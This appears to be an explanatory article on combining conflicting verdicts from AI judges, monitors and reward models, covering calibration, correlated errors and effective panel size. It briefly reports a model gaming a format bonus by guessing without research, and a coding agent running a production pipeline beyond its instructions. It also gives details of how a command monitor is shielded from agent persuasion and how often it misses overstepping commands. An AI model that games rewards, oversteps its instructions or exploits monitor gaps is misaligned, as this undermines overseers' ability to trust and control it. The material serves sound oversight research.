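# Combining conflicting verdicts from several AI overseers or reward models

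## What AI overseers report and what combining their verdicts means

Developers of large language models use other AI systems to check what those models produce. An overseer is any AI system that does this checking, and its verdict is whatever it returns about one item, such as a reply to a user or a command that a coding agent is about to run. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared 16 models that graded records of AI coding sessions, and found that grading a session cost about 4 cents with a good budget model and 42 cents with one of the strongest. Because checks are so cheap, developers often run several overseers on the same item, as a panel, and then have to decide what to do when their verdicts conflict.

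Panels of human experts raise the same problem. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine three climate experts who put the chance of a certain amount of warming at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and point out that there is no obvious way to resolve even this mild disagreement. Combining verdicts is more complicated for AI panels because their members often return different kinds of verdict, and because some of those verdicts feed a training process that will exploit any error in them.

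### Judges, monitors and reward models

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic version as a function that takes an item and a fixed context, such as a grading rubric, and returns a verdict. Because the context is fixed, a judge that reads only a transcript cannot check whether the code in it ran. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a judge to audit new models. In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator model probed the new model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a separate judge scored the new model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

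A monitor watches an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step work with tools such as a command line) and flags suspect actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor that decides whether each potentially risky command from the company's coding agent may run. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve a command. Anthropic made this arrangement the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

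A reward model gives each output a numerical score, and training then adjusts the language model to score higher. Developers usually train the reward model on people's choices between two responses. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a language model, uses a reward model in its last stage to make answers concise, helpful and harmless, qualities that no program can verify. This stage comes last because a language model can easily learn to raise a learned reward without improving its answers, and starting late shortens the time it trains on that reward.

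These names describe what a system does more than how it is built. An earlier stage of the same recipe trains the model to answer questions by searching the web, using rewards from an LLM judge that scores answers from 0 to 1. The judge sometimes gives the same answer different scores.

### Labels, scores, preferences and probabilities

The monitor in Claude Code returns a label: block or allow. Apollo Research's judges return a score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). Anyone can turn a score into a label by choosing a cut-off, but the choice also determines who appears to disagree. In one of Apollo's cases an agent had instructions to fix a bug and write tests, and ran a full production pipeline as well. Seven judges scored the session 2, 5, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. With a cut-off of 7, three of them flag it and four do not. With a cut-off of 5 the count is six to one. (The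 reference severity was 8, though that figure comes from a more elaborate pipeline of models, so it is a careful opinion and not the truth.)

Scores can also be good for one purpose and poor for another. If a team wants the 50 worst sessions out of thousands, the judge only has to rank them correctly. If every session that scores above 8 goes to a human, the scores themselves also have to be accurate. Apollo Research measured both and found that the best models on one were not always the best on the other.

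In the common design for reward models, named Bradley–Terry after its underlying statistical model, only the difference between two scores has meaning. That difference determines the predicted probability that people prefer one response to the other, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. A raw score therefore means little on its own. In *Rufus-Air*, for example, the reward model's scores averaged 12.08 for responses that people had rejected in one dataset and −4.23 for responses that people had preferred in another. A developer who averages the raw scores of two reward models is combining scales with different zero points, and quite possibly different units.

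A preference names the better of two outputs. Developers often report a new model's progress as the share of comparisons in which an LLM judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed older model. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn against treating preferences and scores as two views of the same opinion. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

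The last form is a probability, such as "0.9 that this change is harmful". It is the easiest to combine because it refers to a stated claim and uses a scale that all overseers share, at least in principle. But there are several ways to get a probability from a language model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates the probabilities a model assigns to its own output tokens from the confidence it states in words and from behaviour such as hedging. A model can be reliable on one of these and unreliable on another, so a panel that mixes them is combining different kinds of measurement.

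### What a verdict is worth as evidence

How much an overseer's verdict should change our confidence in a claim depends first on the base rate, the share of all items for which the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a standard example. A drug test detects 95% of users and clears 90% of non-users, and 3% of the population uses the drug. A person who tests positive has only a 22.7% chance of being a user, because there are so many non-users that their false positives outnumber the true positives.

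The arithmetic is simpler with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a verdict is how many times more probable that verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In an example from Yudkowsky (2016), *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, the prior odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 4, and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the new odds are 3 to 4, which is a 43% chance that the patient is sick.

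The same calculation can be done with real numbers from Anthropic's monitor. It blocked 83% of 52 commands in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands. A block is therefore roughly 200 times as likely for an overstepping command as for an ordinary one. This ratio is uncertain because 52 cases are few and the two rates come from different collections of commands. An "allow" is much weaker evidence. It divides the odds that a command oversteps by only about six, because the monitor lets 17% of overstepping commands through.

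The strength of the evidence depends on the set-up as well as the underlying model. The monitor works in two stages, which use the same model and almost the same prompt. The first stage is fast and is instructed to err towards blocking. It catches 93.4% of the bad commands but also stops 8.5% of the ordinary ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 11. Only flagged commands go on to the second stage, where the model reasons at more length.

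Even a likelihood ratio of 200 can leave a claim improbable if the base rate is low. A block from the full monitor raises the probability to about 96% when the base rate is 10%, but only to about 2% when it is one in ten thousand. Rates that low are plausible. IT Brief Australia, a trade news site, reported in 2026 that OpenAI's monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, among tens of millions of records of its internal coding agents. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests.

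An overseer's stated probability can be taken at face value only if the overseer is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the changes that a calibrated overseer gives a 0.7 probability of being harmful, 70% turn out to be harmful. LLM judges can be far from calibrated. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that the first of two responses was better, over 490 pairs. Where the judge's answers were between 0.6 and 0.8, they averaged 0.69, but the first response won 46% of the time. The token probabilities were even less accurate. Where they averaged 0.98, the first response won 61% of the time.

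A calibrated overseer can also be uninformative. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a predictor that always states the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell one case from another. If 10% of code changes are harmful, an overseer that answers 0.1 every time passes any calibration test, but its likelihood ratio is always 1.

When there is more than one overseer, it also matters whether their verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth about an item is known, one overseer's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their verdicts are conditionally independent, both monitors will miss 1% of harmful changes. But if the second monitor copies the first, both will miss the same 10%, and the second verdict adds no information.

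Counts from a study in Anthropic's account of the new default can be used to test conditional independence between a human reviewer and an AI monitor. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding task, and at one point swapped an ordinary permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the monitor blocked 89%. Because every command was dangerous, conditional independence would require the testers to refuse equally often whether the monitor blocked the command or allowed it. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that the monitor blocked (15%) and 6 of the 116 that it allowed (5%), so commands that got past the monitor were also more likely to get past a person. Overseers built on related models tend to share errors as well.

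### What the combined verdict is for

A developer may combine verdicts to estimate a fact, choose an action, or supply a training signal, and the same rule may not suit all three purposes. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single way of merging opinions suits every occasion. They assess each method separately for accuracy and for how well it guides a group's actions.

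When overseers estimate a fact, their combined probability should be as close to the truth as their reports allow. Dietrich and List contrast this aim with a procedural one, that the result should represent the group's members fairly. The procedural aim matters much less for a panel of models than for a committee, because nobody owes a monitor an equal say. If a rule's main defence is fairness, a developer needs another reason to adopt it for such a panel.

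The decision to block a change depends on how much damage each kind of mistake would do, as well as on how likely the change is to be harmful. If a harmful change does ten times as much damage as a needless block, it may well be right to block a change that is probably harmless. When the probability of harm is 0.3, the expected damage from letting the change through is more than four times the expected damage from blocking it. An overseer that returns only "block" has already weighed the two kinds of damage, and anyone who combines its labels adopts that weighting, which may not be written down anywhere.

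Verdicts used for training have to meet different requirements from those used for an estimate. In the web-search stage of *Rufus-Air*, the model produces 16 attempts at each question, and the training signal for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. A judge that overrates every attempt by the same amount therefore does no harm, though it would bias an estimate. The harmful errors are those that the model can find and repeatedly exploit. The recipe at first gave a small bonus for putting an answer in the required format, but its developers removed it after the model learned to get the bonus by guessing without doing any research. A combined reward has to remain reliable while a model searches for its weak points, and accuracy on a fixed set of past outputs does not show that it will.

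For decisions about single items, a disagreement can also be escalated instead of resolved by combining the verdicts. Resolving it means applying a rule to the verdicts already in hand, while escalating it means getting new information by passing the item to a more reliable and more expensive reviewer, human or machine. Claude Code does some of each. Its monitor decides on most commands alone, but after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

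Whether that counts as escalation depends on the human reviewer. The testers who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands were less reliable than the monitor, and their refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but their review adds reliability only if they have the time and a reason to check carefully.

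### One split panel, with numbers

Suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a program, and three overseers assess the same claim, that the change is harmful. Overseers A and B each report a probability of 0.9. Overseer C reports 0.1. About 10% of such changes are harmful, a high rate for routine traffic but a plausible one for changes that a cheap first filter has already picked out. The costs, in arbitrary units, are these:

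| Action | If the change is harmful | If it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 100 | 0 |
| Block it | 0 | 10 |
| Send it for review | 3 | 3 |

Calibrated overseers with different information will sometimes differ this much, so the reports don't show that any overseer is faulty. C's report is ambiguous because 0.1 is the base rate. C may have found evidence that the change is safe which offset some cause for alarm, it may have found nothing either way, or it may always answer 0.1.

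Accepted rules for combining the three reports give probabilities of harm from 0.63 to above 0.99. Much of the spread comes from whether a rule counts A and B as separate evidence and whether it treats C as dissenting or as adding no information. The difference is large enough to change the decision. At 0.63, blocking the change has an expected cost of 3.7, so a review at 3 may be worth buying. Above 0.99, the expected cost of blocking is below 0.1, so the review would cost more than it could save.

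## Working out why the overseers disagree

Overseers A, B and C estimate the probability that a code change is harmful at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. This split could have several causes, and most of them have a better remedy than a rule for combining the numbers. C's estimate may be a fluke, which running C again for a few cents could show. Or C may be estimating whether the change is malicious, while A and B estimate whether it is likely to break something, in which case all three may be right. So it makes sense to look for the cause before combining the estimates, starting with the cheap checks.

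| Possible cause | Check | Sign of this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Run each overseer several times on the same input | The verdict changes between runs | Use the majority or average of several runs |
| Different strictness or use of the scale | Compare pass rates over many shared items | Nearly all disagreements go the same way | Fit each overseer's scores to known outcomes |
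| Bias in one overseer | Swap the order of the answers, or change another irrelevant feature | The verdict follows the irrelevant feature | Run both versions and discard verdicts that change |
| Different information | Give every overseer the same evidence | The verdicts converge | Share the evidence |
| Different readings of the question | Compare written reasons | The reasons answer different questions | Rewrite the question and run it again |
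| Competent people also differ | Ask several qualified people, with the same evidence | The people split too | Choose a standard, or report the split |

Comparing pass rates requires a record of many items, because a single score of 0.1 isn't enough to tell whether C is generally lenient. The other checks can start with the disputed item.

### Random variation

Language models can return different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from their word choice. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at this setting. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. The changes cluster on close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict changed at least once. At temperature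 1.0, which allows more randomness, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two judges changed about 14% of their verdicts.

A more recent judge was more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 records of agents' work eight times each, and a single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. A gap as wide as 0.9 against 0.1 is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though five more runs of C would settle the matter. If C gives 0.1 every time, its score is consistent but could still be wrong.

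### Different strictness

Two overseers may rank items in much the same way and still often disagree on verdicts because one has a stricter threshold for passing them. A developer needs a measure of agreement to detect this. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that the percentage of matching verdicts overstates consistency when one verdict is much more common than the others. For example, two monitors that each flag 2% of commands at random would agree on 96% of them.

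Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p be the observed share of matching verdicts, and let e be the share that would match if the overseers kept their pass rates but gave their verdicts independently. Kappa is (p − e) / (1 − e), which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the two random monitors.

A panel at Microsoft shows how much of a disagreement strictness can explain. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, tested AI systems on questions about office documents. Experts broke each reference answer into short claims, and three judges decided separately whether a system's answer stated each claim. Over the benchmark's 5,414 expert-level claims, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5%, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. The pairs of judges split as follows (a few of the entries come from the published ones by arithmetic):

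| Pair | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Gap in pass rates | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 52.8% | 36.1% | 11.1% | 9.9 points | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 40.7% | 45.3% | 14.0% | 11.9 points | 0.724 |
| Claude and Gemini | 41.4% | 36.5% | 22.1% | 21.8 points | 0.579 |

Claude and Gemini disagreed on 22.1% of verdicts, and their pass rates differ by 21.8 points, so nearly all the disagreements must have been claims that Claude passed and Gemini failed. Random variation would have produced disagreements in both directions, so the two seem to rank the claims similarly but set different thresholds for passing. Their kappa is 0.579, and no pair of judges with pass rates this far apart could score above about 0.58.

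Shaik and colleagues also attribute the pattern to strictness. They settle each claim by majority vote and argue that all three judges are needed, but their disagreement rates imply that the other two judges outvoted GPT-5.4 on only about 1.5% of claims. The vote therefore mostly reproduces the verdicts of GPT-5.4, whose strictness falls between that of the other two, and this level of strictness isn't necessarily the right one.

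Pass rates can't show which judge is right. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of 25,600 training outputs. In the quarter with the largest disagreements, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating 99.61% of the time. In one of the cases the researchers read, the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the answer said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 and a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96. Liu and colleagues describe the difference between the judges as leniency, which is a fair description of the overall pattern, but in this case the lenient rating is a mistake.

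### Putting verdicts on one scale

The best way to correct for strictness is to have every overseer score a set of items whose true answers are known. For each overseer, the developer calculates how often the claim was true at each score, then replaces the score with that frequency. When there are too few items to count each score separately, developers usually fit a curve. Logistic regression, for instance, models the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true as a straight line that rises with the score. The line's height corrects for strictness, and its slope corrects for how widely the overseer spreads its scores.

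Suppose judges D and E rate code changes for harm on a scale from 1 to 10. D rarely goes above 6, while E often gives an 8 to harmless changes. The fitted lines are:

- for D, log-odds = score − 5.6
- for E, log-odds = 0.8 × score − 6.0

D gives a new change a 6 and E gives it an 8. Both lines give log-odds of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60, so the judges agree. If both had given the change a 7, they would have seemed to agree, but D's 7 means a probability of 0.80 and E's means 0.40.

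These probabilities hold only where harmful changes are as common as among the labelled items. If half of the labelled changes were harmful, a probability of 0.60 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.5. In traffic where 10% of changes are harmful, the same scores imply a probability of only 0.14, though D and E still agree with each other.

Stated probabilities need the same treatment, because judges can be badly overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that was subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose correctly 49.7% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 39 points on average. Using the share of matching answers across ten runs as its confidence widened the gap to 47 points, and using its token probabilities widened it to 45. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the most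 accurate judge when asked to state its confidence, chose correctly 77% of the time and had a gap of 12 points. Newer models may do better.

Overconfidence can make a mild disagreement look severe. If 60% of the changes that A rates at 0.9 turn out to be harmful, and 30% of those that C rates at 0.1, the real gap between them is 30 percentage points rather than 80. In the running example, the probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have already been corrected for overconfidence.

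Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured some of the limits of recalibration. Twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, although all twelve correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). Without correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points. Shifting each judge's scores by a constant reduced it to 167 with 10 human-scored essays and 160 with 100. Ten labels were therefore enough to get most of the benefit of a constant shift, but most of the error remained. Some of that error comes from imperfections in the human scores, but the judges also disagree about particular essays in ways that no change of scale can fix. Repeat runs made the scores more stable but not more accurate.

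A fit can also go out of date when an overseer's model is updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was 133 points stricter than version 4.5 on the same essays. The developer should therefore have the new version score the labelled items again. If there are no labels, statistical models can estimate strictness from the pattern of verdicts, under assumptions best discussed alongside Bayes' rule.

### Bias and missing information

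Some overseers give stable verdicts because they are consistently biased by the order in which they read the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B gave highly repeatable verdicts, yet the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the expected 50%. The gap was 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same family. Repeating a comparison in the same order won't expose this bias, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. Swapping the order exposes it, and if the winner changes, the developer should record no preference.

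Judges that score one answer at a time need a different test. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions, then converted the scores back. The change affected every judge to some degree, so the scores depended partly on the numerals and not only on the descriptions. A comparable test for a monitor of code changes might alter the author's name. These tests can find a bias that every overseer shares, but people may not think to run them because a shared bias produces no disagreement (estimating how many independent opinions a panel contains deals with such common errors).

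Missing information can look like poor judgment. One of Ayyagari's benchmarks included follow-up requests such as "revise your previous answer", and the judges graded the replies without seeing the earlier answer. A judge with the whole conversation could reasonably have reached the opposite verdict. In the running example, C may have read the test results while A and B read only the changed lines. The developer can check this by giving A and B the test results and asking again. If both drop to 0.2, the disagreement is resolved, and the developer has a better answer than any average of the old reports.

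Sometimes a developer withholds information on purpose, as Anthropic does when it hides an agent's commentary from the monitor. Sharing everything would defeat that purpose, so it is better to leave the reports as they are and combine them as evidence from different sources.

### Same observations, different priorities

An overseer's overall verdict depends on which qualities it detects in a response and how much weight it gives each one. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having 21 judges choose the better response in 50,013 pairs and also compare the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

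Judges who chose opposite winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges who chose the same winner. These figures exclude two judges with severe position bias and count only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders. On one pair of workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful, but they disagreed about which mattered more.

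Cao and colleagues also found that when two judges had at least 20 attribute comparisons in common and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases. If differing priorities cause the disagreement, the remedy is to set the priorities explicitly. Keeping each judge's attribute comparisons but fitting new weights to reference labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

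Average agreement was high, but when judges chose opposite winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on whose final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy. Chance agreement would be 50%. Changing the weights can't settle a dispute about facts. For a code change, asking each overseer separately whether the change deletes data or goes beyond the user's request shows whether they disagree about the facts or about how much each one matters. If they disagree about whether the change deletes data, someone should run it in a test environment.

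### Why averaging cannot settle what the question means

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners for the Thai bar, the national qualifying exam for lawyers, grade the same essays using the same model answers and official grading rules. The rules did not say how to grade an essay that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave such essays 1 or 2 out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The examiners agreed well on the two questions where the rules were clear.

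The three examiners scored the essay 1.5, 7 and 7, but they were grading different things. The first judged whether the essay's reasoning is usable without the missing section, while the other two graded the reasoning that is there. The average, 5.2, is too high for the first question and too low for the second. Averaging is sensible when examiners measure the same thing with some error, because their errors partly cancel. Adding examiners wouldn't help here, because the average would settle at a number that depends on what share of them answered each question.

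The same goes for the code change. If A and B score how likely it is to break something and C scores how likely it is to be malicious, the average of 0.63 isn't the probability of either. A careless change that wipes a database could deserve 0.9 for breaking something and 0.1 for malice. The developer has to decide which harm matters, or ask the overseers about each separately.

Models may agree with each other even when a question is ambiguous. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models grade the same essays, and on the contested essays, 22 of them gave scores in or near the majority's range. None consistently reproduced the stricter reading. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a question is clear, and their written reasons are worth reading even when the verdicts match. If the reasons reveal an ambiguity, a small edit may fix it. Shaik and colleagues found that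 the criterion "States downloads should be blocked" didn't specify which downloads or which devices, so they rewrote it to cover sensitive documents on devices that break company rules.

Some disagreements survive a clear question and shared evidence. People may reasonably differ over whether a comment is toxic, and an overseer that must answer yes or no then has to pick one of two defensible answers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking for every answer that the rater considers reasonable. Suppose one overseer would accept only "yes" and another would accept either. Forced to choose, they may look opposed, but their fuller answers are compatible. If one accepts only "yes" and the other only "no", the developer has to choose a standard or hand the decision to someone with the authority to make it. (Such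 items also cause trouble when human labels serve as the test of a panel.)

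## Estimating how many independent opinions a panel contains

Overseers A and B both put the probability of harm at 0.9, while C disagrees. If A and B usually make different mistakes, their agreement is strong evidence that the change is harmful. If they usually make the same mistakes, B's report adds little to A's, and C's dissent deserves more weight than it would get in a two-to-one vote. We can't tell which is true from a single change, so we need a record of their past errors. A record of how often they agree isn't enough, because two accurate overseers agree most of the time by both being right.

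### What independent judges could achieve

The classic argument for large panels is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each juror is right with the same probability, above one half, and the jurors' votes are conditionally independent. The majority's accuracy then rises as the jury grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%.

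If nine judges are each independently right 68% of the time, the probability that exactly j of them are right is C(9, j) × 0.68^j × 0.32^(9 − j), where C(9, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of nine. The majority is right when at least five judges are, so we add the probabilities for j from 5 to 9, which gives 0.192 + 0.272 + 0.248 + 0.132 + 0.031 = 0.875. The majority is therefore right 87.5% of the time, and with 25 such judges it would be right about 97% of the time.

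The theorem fails when some items mislead most of the judges. Suppose that 30% of items contain a trap. Each judge is right on 87% of ordinary items but only 24% of traps, and within each kind of item the judges err independently. Each judge is right 68% of the time overall, but the majority of nine is right only 71% of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary items right and nearly all the traps wrong. Adding more judges would make the majority slightly less accurate, since a panel of thousands would get every trap wrong and be right 70% of the time.

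### The effective number of votes

The correlation between two judges' errors measures this dependence, with each judge scored 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right. The correlation is 0 if the errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example with traps, it is 0.38.

Now suppose that each of k judges has errors with variance v, and that the average correlation between pairs is r. The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

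(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This n is the effective number of votes. It equals k when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they are identical. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges at that correlation can't raise n above 1/r, or 2.56.

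The formula assumes the judges are about equally error-prone, and it describes the precision of their average. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how the errors cluster.

### Nine judges and two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the judge picks the better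 of two responses, and the dataset has its own answer key.

Kohli estimated how often each judge mistook one label for another at three levels of human disagreement. To find out what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli then simulated votes with those error rates and no other connection between the judges.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Accuracy if independent | Best single judge |
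|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

(The 94% for MNLI is higher than the 87.5% from the jury theorem mainly because there are three labels. Wrong votes can split between two of them, so the right label may win with only four votes.)

On the three datasets with human labels, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the prediction for independent judges. The best single judge roughly equalled the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other two. That comparison slightly favors the single judge, since Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. Ambiguous items don't explain much of the shortfall. On MNLI, sorting the items by how much people disagreed accounted for only 6.8% of it.

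All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but unanimity is much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. Nine independent judges who agreed would be wrong about 0.02% of the time, compared with 9.1% for this panel. Two independent judges who were each right 68% of the time and picked either wrong label equally often would be right 90% of the time when they agreed, about the same as these nine. A developer who reviews only disputed items would miss the 29 items on which all nine gave the same wrong label, which is a reason to audit some unanimous verdicts as well.

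Better ways of combining the votes recovered little of the shortfall. The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, closed 10.5% of it on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Weighting them by the measured correlations raised accuracy by 1.4 points on RewardBench but lowered it by 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

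Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated judges. This is probably true if it means that no scheme can match nine independent judges, because the votes don't contain the missing information. But weights can still help. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would have closed almost half the gap (6.5 of 14 points). The discussion of Bayes' rule covers methods that model the dependence between judges.

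The tasks limit how far these numbers apply to other panels. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" are answers that many people also gave. This doesn't fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.67 on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. All four tasks involve choosing between fixed labels, and correlation may differ in code review or when grading long answers.

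Panels of newer models have not been worth more votes on the same tasks. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, on the three datasets with human labels. The panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's panel of nine. On a fourth task, spotting toxic comments, a different panel of 32 was worth 1.68. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

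### Why a panel can still beat a single judge

Other studies have found that panels work well. In the best-known early one, *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues compared a panel of three small models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. The judges decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. On three datasets, the panel's agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, compared with 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also cost seven to eight times as much as the panel.

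But GPT-4 wasn't a member of the panel. The panel's best member scored 0.749, 0.902 and 0.873, so the panel was barely better on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. GPT-4's low score was also partly due to its prompt. An instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel still had a practical advantage. The best member was Haiku on two datasets and Command R on the other, and a developer without labels wouldn't have known which to pick. The panel scored close to the best member on all three.

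In the study of coding-agent monitors that supplied the seven conflicting scores earlier, Apollo Research found that averaging severity scores from different models consistently beat averaging several runs of the same model. Averaging repeated runs leaves a model's bias in place, whereas different models' biases partly offset each other, as when one underrates a leaked password and another overrates it. The gains over the best single judge were small, though. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference severities, adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Even these gains are upper bounds, because Apollo picked the best combinations on the same data it used to score them. The model-written reference severities may also share the judges' mistakes.

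These results are consistent because each study compares the panel with something different. A panel worth about two votes is better than one judge run many times, which is worth little more than one vote. It is usually better than a typical member too. Whether it beats its best member depends on how far ahead that member is, since a majority vote counts weaker judges equally. On SNLI the best judge was 6.5 points ahead of the panel, while Verga's three judges were more evenly matched. A panel worth two votes will always fall far short of nine independent judges. The form of the verdict may also matter, because averaging severity scores lets one judge's harshness offset another's leniency, while a vote on labels loses the size of each error.

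### Models from the same and different families

Using models from different developers is the obvious way to get independent opinions, and Apollo Research's data support it. The errors of different Claude models had correlations of up to 0.78, and those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had a correlation of 0.76. Two judges with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to 2 / 1.78 = 1.12 independent votes. The Gemini models did not show this pattern, but all of the best combinations used models from more than one developer.

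In Kohli's panel, sharing a model family made much less difference. Pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all crossed families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

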